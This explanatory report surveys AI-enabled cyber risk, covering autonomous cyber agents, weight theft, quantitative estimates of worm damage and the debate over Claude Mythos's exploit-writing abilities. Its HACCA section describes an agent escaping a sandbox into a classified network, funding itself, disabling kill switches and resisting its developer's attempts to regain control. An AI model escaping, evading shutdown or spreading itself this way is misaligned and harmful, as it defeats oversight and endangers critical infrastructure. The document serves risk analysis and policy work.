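Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University had described a similar weapon in June 2025, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They divided an attack into seven stages and argued that specialised AI tools could already complete, or nearly complete, the first six. In the seventh, the agent decides for itself how to achieve its objective. They considered this stage the weakest link and called a reliable system for it "a technical possibility", but still thought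 the world would almost certainly face such agents long before superintelligence.

Dubber and Lazar argued that the agents would be dangerous because armed forces would design them to attack electricity, fuel and water, since threatening those services is a way of coercing an enemy. The agents could also copy themselves and spread, whereas a robot weapon that escapes its operators eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. A small country might build a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. Governments that wanted such weapons badly enough might deploy them before testing them properly.

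The HACCA report is much more doubtful about coercion. A threat works only if the enemy believes it, but a state that reveals its access to an enemy's power grid helps the enemy remove that access. Rival states' cyber operations won political concessions only 4% of the time between 2000 and 2014. These problems affect both the dead hand and "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. A government could announce a dead hand without revealing how it works, as nuclear powers do with some of their plans, but its enemies might reasonably think it was bluffing.

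Dubber and Lazar's main example, in which an agent wipes a country's voter records eight days before an election, is also far from a catastrophe. It would be a serious attack on a democracy, but the example doesn't show how an agent would go on to cause the mass deaths that the paper's definition of catastrophe suggests. The HACCA report is more specific about the damage and what could prevent it.

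### Autonomous agents as independent attackers

The operators of a HACCA could lose control of it in several ways. It might pursue an aim its developers did not intend, an enemy might take it over, or several agents might interact in a way nobody foresaw. In the HACCA report's fictional example, set in 2029, American intelligence agencies test an agent in a sandbox and give it access to its own weights so that it can practise making backup copies. It finds a flaw and escapes into a classified network. The agencies think they have removed it, but months later a new attacker that behaves much like the agent begins breaking into cloud companies around the world.

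To last after escaping, the agent would need to earn or steal enough money and computing power to cover its own costs. It would have to keep pursuing the same aim, even though its objectives could drift over time. It would also have to resist its developer's attempts to regain control. Outsiders or developers have used kill switches to stop malicious software such as WannaCry and the Mozi botnet, so the agent would need to have no kill switch or be able to disable it. Finally, enough copies would have to survive attempts by police, governments and cloud companies to shut them down.

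Funding its own operation is probably the hardest task for an early agent. The HACCA report says loss of control "would not be likely with early HACCAs", which might fail before doing much damage. If later ones could support themselves, authorities might still contain them through constant pressure, as they do with human cybercriminals. The report calls these survivors "roaches of the internet". But removing them completely could be very difficult, since botnets have stayed active for years despite police action.

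Two developments could upset this balance. Agents might become able to learn efficiently after release, so that each gain in ability helped them obtain more resources. They might also find protection. In Myanmar, scam centres pay local militias to leave them alone, and a rogue agent could try a similar bargain with corrupt officials, perhaps while posing as a human gang. This would require far better negotiating skills than hacking does, and the paper calls the scenario "highly speculative". An agent with military aims left over from its original instructions could be especially dangerous, because it might not share a government's reasons for restraint.

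A rogue agent that is hard to remove may still be unable to cause a catastrophe. AI companies would normally have better models and far more computing power than the agent, and could use them for defence. The HACCA report tentatively concludes that rogue agents could reach highly destructive abilities before anyone else only under certain conditions, most importantly that the leading companies slow or pause their own development while the agents keep improving. This is a stronger argument against pausing defensive work after an escape than against pausing development beforehand, when a pause might prevent the agent from existing.

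### The estimate of 2028 to 2030

The HACCA report estimates that these agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It bases this on the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The report takes one month of work, about 192 hours, as a rough target for a HACCA and calculates how many times the present length would have to double to reach it.

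For software engineering, they started from measurements by the research organisation METR. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, could complete tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes, and this length had been doubling about every seven months. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(192 / 6.57) ≈ 4.9,

which takes about 34 months. For hacking, they used figures from the UK's AI Security Institute.

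| Type of task | Starting length | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| Hacking | 1 hour 20 minutes, about mid-2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |

The paper calls this a "naive extrapolation" and a "suggestive sketch". The choice of target doesn't change the result much. If a HACCA needed to complete six months of work instead of one, the range would move to between 2030 and early 2032. The required success rate matters about as much. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2 could handle tasks of only 55 minutes, which at the same doubling rate would delay the software date until about the middle of 2030. An attacker who gets only one chance against a careful defender may need a success rate above 80%, while one who can easily retry may need a much lower rate.

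More seriously, the tests leave out some of the abilities a HACCA would need, such as staying hidden for months and coordinating many copies while defenders try to stop it. If any one of these improves slowly, it will delay the whole system. OpenAI's models have already beaten the UK institute's hardest cyber range, so 2030 now looks like a late estimate for the hacking skills. Their success is only weak evidence about when an agent could finance itself and survive a serious effort to shut it down.

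### Stealing a frontier model

Attackers who stole the weights of a dangerous model might not need to develop one themselves. At the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 roundtable, several participants called the theft of model weights a strategic and geopolitical risk that went well beyond the company's commercial loss. Weights can represent billions of dollars of research, yet many AI companies had security closer to that of a university or a start-up. The participants were particularly worried that a company might discover a theft late, or only when someone else told it.

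To cause a disaster with a stolen model, the thieves would have to run it, remove or avoid its safeguards, and use it to do something they could not have done otherwise. Running it requires expensive chips and people who understand such systems. According to the HACCA report, theft could help China if its AI industry fell far enough behind, but Russia would find a stolen model harder to exploit because so many of its specialists have left since the invasion of Ukraine. A criminal gang would probably have even more trouble, unless it sold or published the weights for others to run.

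The last step, from the stolen model to the harm, is the weakest, at least for biological and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the practical barriers to making a biological weapon remain significant, and thinks AI is unlikely to help non-state groups build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term. The step is shorter for a cyberattack, since the thieves could start using the model against real networks straight away.

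A stolen model should be compared with the best open-weight model, which anyone can download legally. Open-weight models generally lag behind the leading ones, so a thief gains a temporary lead. That lead may be very useful to an intelligence agency planning a particular operation and much less useful to someone who can wait. However, the developer can't monitor or withdraw the stolen copy, and defenders may need longer than the lead lasts to fix the flaws that the model finds.

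Participants at the roundtable proposed treating frontier models more like advanced biological research, with stricter vetting of staff, tighter access and better physical security. They acknowledged that these measures would be expensive and make the companies' work harder. The measures would also have to protect against employees, since someone with legitimate access might be able to copy a model's weights without hacking anything.

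## Estimating the damage from AI-built worms, 2025 to 2026

Most of the scenarios that specialists had written by early 2026 included no estimate of likelihood or cost. Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate both for one of them, asking how much more damage worms like WannaCry and NotPetya would do if AI enabled many more people to write elite exploits. GovAI published their report in 2026, but they had collected the forecasts by January, before Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

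### Why worms, and why elite exploits

The report covers only data-damaging worms, which encrypt, wipe or corrupt files on large numbers of computers. Worms that only clog networks do less lasting harm, and the damage from a botnet depends mostly on whom its owner attacks. Spying and attacks on infrastructure require a much wider set of skills, so it is harder to tell which new AI ability would make them more common. Halstead and Righetti thought that how common worms were depended mostly on one narrow skill. Many people also showed around 2000 that they would release a worm if they could.

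Under their full definition, an elite exploit must give the attacker at least an administrator's powers over the machine, and more than 10 million systems must be vulnerable to it. EternalBlue qualified, with about 400 million computers vulnerable before Microsoft released a patch.

Such exploits seem to be expensive to make. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, which would have cost between $182,000 and $910,000 if one to five people worked on it. By comparison, a ransomware payload like WannaCry's sells for about $1,000. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one. If ordinary hackers could write them, the supply would grow so much that the price would collapse. In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for an exploit of roughly this kind against Android phones, and after six months it had no viable entries.

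The dates of past worms support the same conclusion. The only major data-damaging worms since 2009 were the two that followed the leak of EternalBlue. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools. It had no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it after it drew press attention.

The leak is also the best evidence that an exploit isn't enough to build a damaging worm. Anyone could download EternalBlue, yet in the month or two when it was most useful, only two states built a damaging worm with it, and North Korea's was full of errors. Plenty of lone hackers presumably wanted to, so the rest of the work must have been too hard or too slow for them. Halstead and Righetti accept this, but reply that a model able to write elite exploits would probably be good at the rest too, because both tasks are mostly programming. This is plausible,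 and much of their estimate depends on it.

Attackers without an elite exploit might instead combine several weaker ones, infect popular websites, or build a worm that rewrites its own code to get past defences. Halstead and Righetti left these possibilities out but acknowledge that AI might make some of them feasible sooner. A company that tested its models only for elite exploits could therefore miss a danger that arrives earlier.

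### The model and the survey

The risk model uses the five classes of attacker on the RAND scale, from hobbyists to the most capable states. "Capability" is the chance that an attacker in a class could build the worm within a year. "Willingness" is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would launch it if able. Multiplying them gives p, the chance that the class attacks that year. The chance of at least one attack is then

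P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack. Adding the five chances of attack would count a year with two attackers twice. Multiplying P by the damage from one worm gives the expected damage for the year. The model stops at the first major worm because that worm might frighten organisations into improving their security or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti had no good way to tell which.

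They estimated the inputs themselves and also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Of 33 people invited, 21 answered in July and August 2025 and 17 in December and January. Thirteen in each wave were "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting tournaments, and the rest were cybersecurity experts. Participants received about $700 each on average, and a 16-page version of the report without the authors' estimates.

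The survey described two scenarios. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the uplift scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the leading models let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. Anyone can download these models, and they have no safeguards.

The table gives the median baseline estimates from the authors, the experts and the forecasters, in that order.

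| Attacker | Approximate number | Willing to launch a worm | Able to write an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Lone professional | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Well-known criminal group | 100 to 1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
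| State such as North Korea or Iran | 10 to 50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| Most capable states | 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

Everyone agreed that the people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. The biggest disagreement was about criminal groups. Halstead and Righetti put these groups' willingness at only 4%, partly because they very likely had the ability from 1998 to 2008 but never released a worm they could expect to cause national or global damage. The forecasters may have thought that at least one of several hundred groups would release such a worm. The experts put the most capable states' willingness at 35%, which is hard to reconcile with history, since those states have launched one such worm in about 26 years, a rate of about 4% a year.

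Only four experts answered the questions behind this table, so one changed answer could shift a median substantially. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Where the evidence on capability was ambiguous, Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates towards the respondents', which accounts for some of the agreement in the last two columns.

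### A worst case near $100 billion

Halstead and Righetti did not ask respondents how much a single worm would cost. They worked this out themselves, starting with what WannaCry might have done without its kill switch. At the rate it was spreading, six more hours would have meant five more doublings of its 230,000 infections:

230,000 × 2⁵ ≈ 7.4 million machines.

Their own version of this calculation puts the damage at $66 billion. If nobody had installed the patch, the worm would have reached every vulnerable computer after 13 more hours and caused $3.9 trillion in damage. They are right to reject that figure, because a worm slows down as it runs out of new machines and defenders start disconnecting theirs. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may also have had to stop work already, so losing the rest costs it less.

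Two more estimates extrapolate from NotPetya's damage in Ukraine. If a worldwide version had cost every country 0.5% of GDP, the loss that Ukraine's finance minister claimed there, the total would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's roughly 2 billion computers, the share that one official said it destroyed in Ukraine, replacing them at $500 each would have cost $50 billion. (Halstead and Righetti print $25 billion, but their inputs multiply to $50 billion.) Both estimates rest on claims that nobody can check, and the second leaves out lost business.

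Lloyd's of London gave a more detailed estimate in its 2019 "Bashe" scenarios. In these, ransomware arrives in a phishing email and forwards itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It infects between 30 million and about 73 million computers and costs $85 billion to $193 billion, or less than $3,000 per computer. By comparison, Halstead and Righetti estimated about $17,000 per computer for NotPetya and concluded that worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms would have cost around $100 billion.

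Computers have become harder to infect since then. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can detect when a machine starts scanning the network. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat $150 billion as a rough upper bound on the damage from a worm today.

The upper bound is reasonable as an order of magnitude, though Lloyd's worst scenario exceeds it. The lower bound is less convincing. It is $10 billion in one place and $1 billion in another, which is about the paper's estimate of WannaCry's cost. A badly made worm could easily do less than $10 billion of damage, and novices using AI might make many such worms.

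### Working the estimate by hand

The authors' medians are enough for a rough version of the baseline. Multiplying willingness by the two kinds of ability gives each class's chance of attacking in a year:

- Most capable states: 0.03 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.0285
- States such as North Korea: 0.04 × 0.33 × 1 = 0.0132
- Criminal groups: 0.04 × 0.06 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0008
- Lone professionals: 0.85 × 0.001 × 0.08 ≈ 0.00007
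- Hobbyists: about 0

The chance of at least one attack is

1 − 0.9715 × 0.9868 × 0.9992 × 0.99993 ≈ 0.042,

or about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. For the damage, take $39 billion, which is the geometric midpoint of $10 billion and $150 billion. The expected damage is then 0.042 × $39 billion ≈ $1.6 billion a year. This is fairly close to the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti put at roughly $1 billion a year since 2009.

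Now suppose AI raises a lone professional's chance of writing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else. That class's chance of attacking becomes

0.85 × 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.017.

The overall chance rises to 5.8%, which adds only about $0.6 billion a year. But if AI also does the rest of the work, so that 8% becomes 100%, the class's chance is

0.85 × 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.21.

The overall chance is then about 25%, and the added damage is about $8 billion a year.

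Halstead and Righetti ran simulations with full ranges for every input and got a similar answer, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added damage from the first major worm. The 90% confidence intervals span a factor of ten to a hundred. The result of the hand calculation changes about thirteenfold depending on whether AI can also build the rest of the worm, so that is probably the most useful thing for a company to test next.

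The calculation has errors in both directions. It assumes that AI doesn't help criminal groups, states or defenders. It also uses the share of hackers who are able to attack, a quarter, as the chance that a hacker who wants to attack is able to. That is correct if only one hacker wants to attack, but if two do, the chance that at least one is able to is 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%. Halstead and Righetti say that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

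The other two groups' medians give much higher baselines, about 38% a year for the experts and 26% for the forecasters. Multiplying medians is crude, but these chances still look too high given that only two worms have done even $1 billion of damage since 2009.

### The respondents' direct forecasts

Respondents in the first wave also estimated the chance that at least one worm would do $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. With the uplift, the experts' median estimate was 41%, 3.5 times their baseline. The forecasters' median was 15%, three times their baseline. Several respondents expected a dangerous period just after a new ability appeared, before defenders had caught up.

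Their forecasts of the total damage from all such worms in 2026 were higher than the risk model's figures for a single worm.

| Group | Baseline | With uplift | Added damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | $52 billion |
| Median forecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | $23 billion |

The report's "tens of billions of dollars" a year comes from these figures. But Halstead and Righetti find the baselines implausible, because they are about ten times the historical average and smaller worms are unlikely to make up the difference. The estimate needs that caveat when quoted. The ratios seem more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. If the uplift multiplies the damage by three to five and the true baseline is about $1 billion a year, it adds $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which is well within the risk model's range.

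Respondents also forecast when AI would reach the level in the uplift scenario. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for forecasters, but their main text gives 2032 and 2030. They think these dates "now appear conservative" because Mythos was so much better at writing exploits. They did not think AI had reached that level yet, because Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public without strong safeguards and none of the model's published exploits met the full definition of an elite exploit. But they could not rule out that a freely downloadable model as good as Mythos would reach it.

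### Rare large losses

Part of the reason the respondents' totals are so high is that they include some chance of an enormous loss. The median forecaster gave a 0.1% baseline chance of worms doing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. Even at the bottom of that range, this adds

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

to the expected damage, as much as the whole historical average. At $3 trillion it adds $3 billion, nearly a third of the median forecaster's baseline.

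A simpler example shows why such risks are hard to compare with ordinary crime. Suppose a worm has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The average loss is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion a year.

A thousand small attacks a year costing $1 million each have the same average. In the insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues start from, the yearly cost of the small attacks would typically vary by only about $30 million. An analyst could measure it well after a single year. The worm would cost nothing in 99 years out of 100, and the chance of a whole decade without one is

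0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If AI tripled the risk of a catastrophic worm to 3% a year, the average loss would also triple, but the chance of a decade without one would still be 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence about whether AI had tripled the risk.

Equal averages also don't make the two equally bad. An insurer that collected $1 billion a year would need a century of premiums to pay for the worm. But the worm's average annual cost is only 0.2% of the roughly $500 billion that routine cybercrime costs each year. On average, a government could save five times as much by reducing that crime by 1% as by preventing the worm entirely. So the case for spending heavily on the worm has to rest on how bad the worst year would be rather than on the average.

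Analysts estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues cite an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. They also advise having a separate group estimate the losses. Halstead and Righetti did not do this, but they checked their damage figure against one from Lloyd's.

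### Restricted release and a head start

The survey compared unrestricted release of the model with two alternatives. In one, the developer keeps the weights, trains the model to refuse to find flaws or write exploits, and tries to stop users from getting around the refusals. In the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations that pay researchers to find flaws get the unrestricted model four months before anyone else can download it.

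The median expert and the median forecaster thought that either policy would reduce the risk of a worm costing over $10 billion. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. They thought restrictions would mostly stop less skilled attackers. More capable attackers could get around a model's refusals or steal its weights, and perhaps sell exploits to others. Companies also have difficulty telling attackers from legitimate security researchers, so the restrictions would slow some defenders too.

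Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough for defenders to find the flaws, write the patches and get users to install them. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install patches. Installation may be much faster now. After serious flaws were found in Microsoft's email servers in 2021, organisations had patched 80% of the servers after 10 days and over 92% after 23. But attackers were already exploiting those flaws, which gave organisations a reason to hurry.

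Halstead and Righetti guess that 90% of users of popular software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. A four-month head start might therefore give defenders enough time to get patches installed for flaws they find in the first few weeks. It wouldn't cover flaws that defenders miss, which attackers could look for indefinitely once they had the model. Developers can also use AI to check new software before selling it, but Halstead and Righetti expect that benefit to take 6 to 12 months to appear, as new software replaces old. A head start of about a year would therefore probably help much more than one of four months.

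### SaferAI's nine risk models

In December 2025 SaferAI published broader estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. To estimate the chance of success, they broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

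Because the four factors multiply, modest improvements add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and a success costs $2 million:

100 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million = $100 million a year.

If AI raises every factor by half, the total grows by 1.5⁴, to about $506 million.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if a model achieved a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. For one of the nine scenarios, they ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Halstead and Righetti's respondents did not discuss their disagreements.

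In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the estimated risk. The estimate rose significantly again under the assumption that AI could reliably solve every task in the two tests. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage.

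This is some evidence against looking for a single bottleneck in every kind of attack, but it doesn't contradict Halstead and Righetti, who chose worms partly because worms seemed to have one. It also suggests that a company that tested only for new exploits could miss much of the added risk.

The numbers themselves deserve less weight. To produce uplift estimates at scale, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The simulated experts agreed fairly well with human experts about probabilities, but they often predicted smaller increases in the number of attacks and the damage, and their estimates were more certain. The gap grew as the test tasks got harder, so if the human experts were right, the simulated ones probably understate the risk from very capable AI. Test scores also have a ceiling, so a model that solves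 every task gets the same estimate as a much better one.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They published the numbers mainly so that experts could see where they disagree.

### What dollar figures leave out

Halstead and Righetti count lost business, clean-up, legal payments and similar costs. They leave out deaths and damage to health, which could add considerably to the total for a worm that shut down hospitals. Valued at $10 million each, a thousand deaths would add $10 billion, about as much as the estimated cost of NotPetya.

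They also leave out political consequences. A worm that crossed borders during a crisis could contribute to a war, and estimates of cleanup costs would not include that harm. They leave out loss of control too, because the model covers only worms that people choose to release and that cannot rewrite their own code. An AI agent that copied itself and adapted to defences would need a different model, and it might keep causing damage after defenders patched one flaw.

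Most of these omissions make the estimate too low, but nobody knows by how much. Switching to a much larger number would be a mistake, because the chance that a worm starts a war is at least as uncertain as the inputs Halstead and Righetti already had trouble estimating. Including it could outweigh all the parts of the estimate they have evidence for.

The respondents' high figures, an added $23 billion to $52 billion a year, would be about 5% to 10% of what routine cybercrime costs. That would be a serious economic problem, but the world economy could absorb it. This is consistent with Halstead's argument in 2025 that even very large cyberattacks had done limited damage. However, the figures are yearly averages, so they don't show how large a single event would be, and most definitions of catastrophe concern a single event. Halstead and Righetti leave open how much risk is acceptable.

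Damage of tens of billions of dollars a year is therefore better described as a large increase in cybercrime than as a catastrophe. The catastrophic risk is the small chance of a worm that costs $100 billion or more, or that stops hospitals and other essential services for long enough to kill many people. The survey gives some idea of how likely a $100 billion worm is, but it doesn't help estimate the chance of many deaths.

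## Claude Mythos and the dispute over who gains, April to June 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Halstead and Righetti had treated exploit-writing as the main bottleneck for destructive worms, and their respondents had not expected AI to put elite exploits within reach of ordinary hackers until around 2030. Security experts soon disagreed about how much better Mythos was than earlier models and whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

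### What Anthropic announced

Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Old flaws aren't always serious, however. Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

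The model's ability to write exploits was a bigger change. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, so these exploits could not have taken over a real user's computer on their own. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs, which the earlier models had never done.

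One exploit let an attacker without a password take complete control of machines running a FreeBSD file-sharing service. The exploit meets two of Halstead and Righetti's conditions for an elite exploit, but the service probably runs on far fewer than the 10 million machines they require.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is better evidence about novices than the 2025 extortion case, where the criminal probably knew a fair amount about hacking. But engineers at an AI company are not typical novices, and Carlini and colleagues don't report how many tried and failed.

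Anthropic gave two main reasons for withholding the model. First, similar abilities would soon spread to people who might use them recklessly, so defenders needed time to prepare. Second, the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine small exploits into complete attacks.

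Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. Eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use it to search their own systems for flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. The company was then adding about 150 organisations. In October it opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

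### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently, partly with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

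AISI also used two cyber ranges, because each challenge tests only a few skills and a real intrusion may take dozens of steps. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from studying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on operational technology. The table also includes Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI first reported on in December.

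| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average | Never finished | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Never finished | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never finished | Not reported |
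| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | Not reported | Never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | All 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | All 12 |

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so its failure was poor evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The later version finished the range within weeks. AISI also found that the model was still improving when it reached its computing limit, which suggests that an attacker with more money would get better results.

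The April ranges were easier than real networks. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. The ranges had no defenders watching and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but AISI could not tell whether it could attack well-defended ones.

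AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can complete, here with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The first rate implies growth of about

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

times a year, and the second about

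2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The HACCA report used the eight-month figure to predict that agents could do a month's worth of hacking work by spring 2030. At the revised rate of 4.7 months per doubling, the 7.2 doublings in that forecast would take about 34 months from mid-2025, which moves the date to spring 2028, though this is still a naive extrapolation.

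The trend is also less certain than it looks. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed human experts on just over a third of all the tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, so the tests could not show at what task length the model would start to fail. But leaving any single model out of the data changes the pre-Mythos doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR imply a similar doubling time for software engineering, about 4.2 months.

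### Results for later models

AISI designed Zero Energy to answer some objections to its earlier ranges. The range has stronger security and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and AISI's chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. If attackers can get similar results, the labour for such an intrusion costs less than a day of a security consultant's time.

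The test still differed from a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so public users would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Results on real products are more mixed. The security lab Irregular sets models tasks on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 63% success rate on the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all difficulties, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks, and that Irregular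 saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

These limits are reassuring for organisations that have such defences, but much less so for small utilities and hospitals. Nobody has published a test of GPT-6 Astra against a competent security team, so it is unclear how well it would do against one.

### The dispute over Mythos

Much of the dispute in the spring came from treating finding flaws and exploiting them as a single skill. Anthropic announced a large improvement in both, but most of the sceptics' evidence is about finding flaws.

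The start-up Aisle claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Bruce Schneier also said that cheaper, public models found similar flaws. If they were right, withholding Mythos did little to stop attackers from finding flaws, since attackers already had tools that could do it. But recognising a flaw is much easier once someone has picked out the right piece of code, and much of an attacker's effort goes into searching millions of lines to find it.

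The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had an experience similar to the one Aisle described. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and reported four others that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools they had already used. But there may have been little left to find, because curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it.

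XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, called Mythos Preview a major advance. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But it was expensive and weaker on tasks that required judgement. XBOW often got equal or better results for less money by giving GPT-5.5 more time. For an attacker with a fixed budget, having the best model may therefore matter less than how much computing the budget buys.

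In June, the research group Epoch AI weighed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also explained that some people had thought the two models were equal because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

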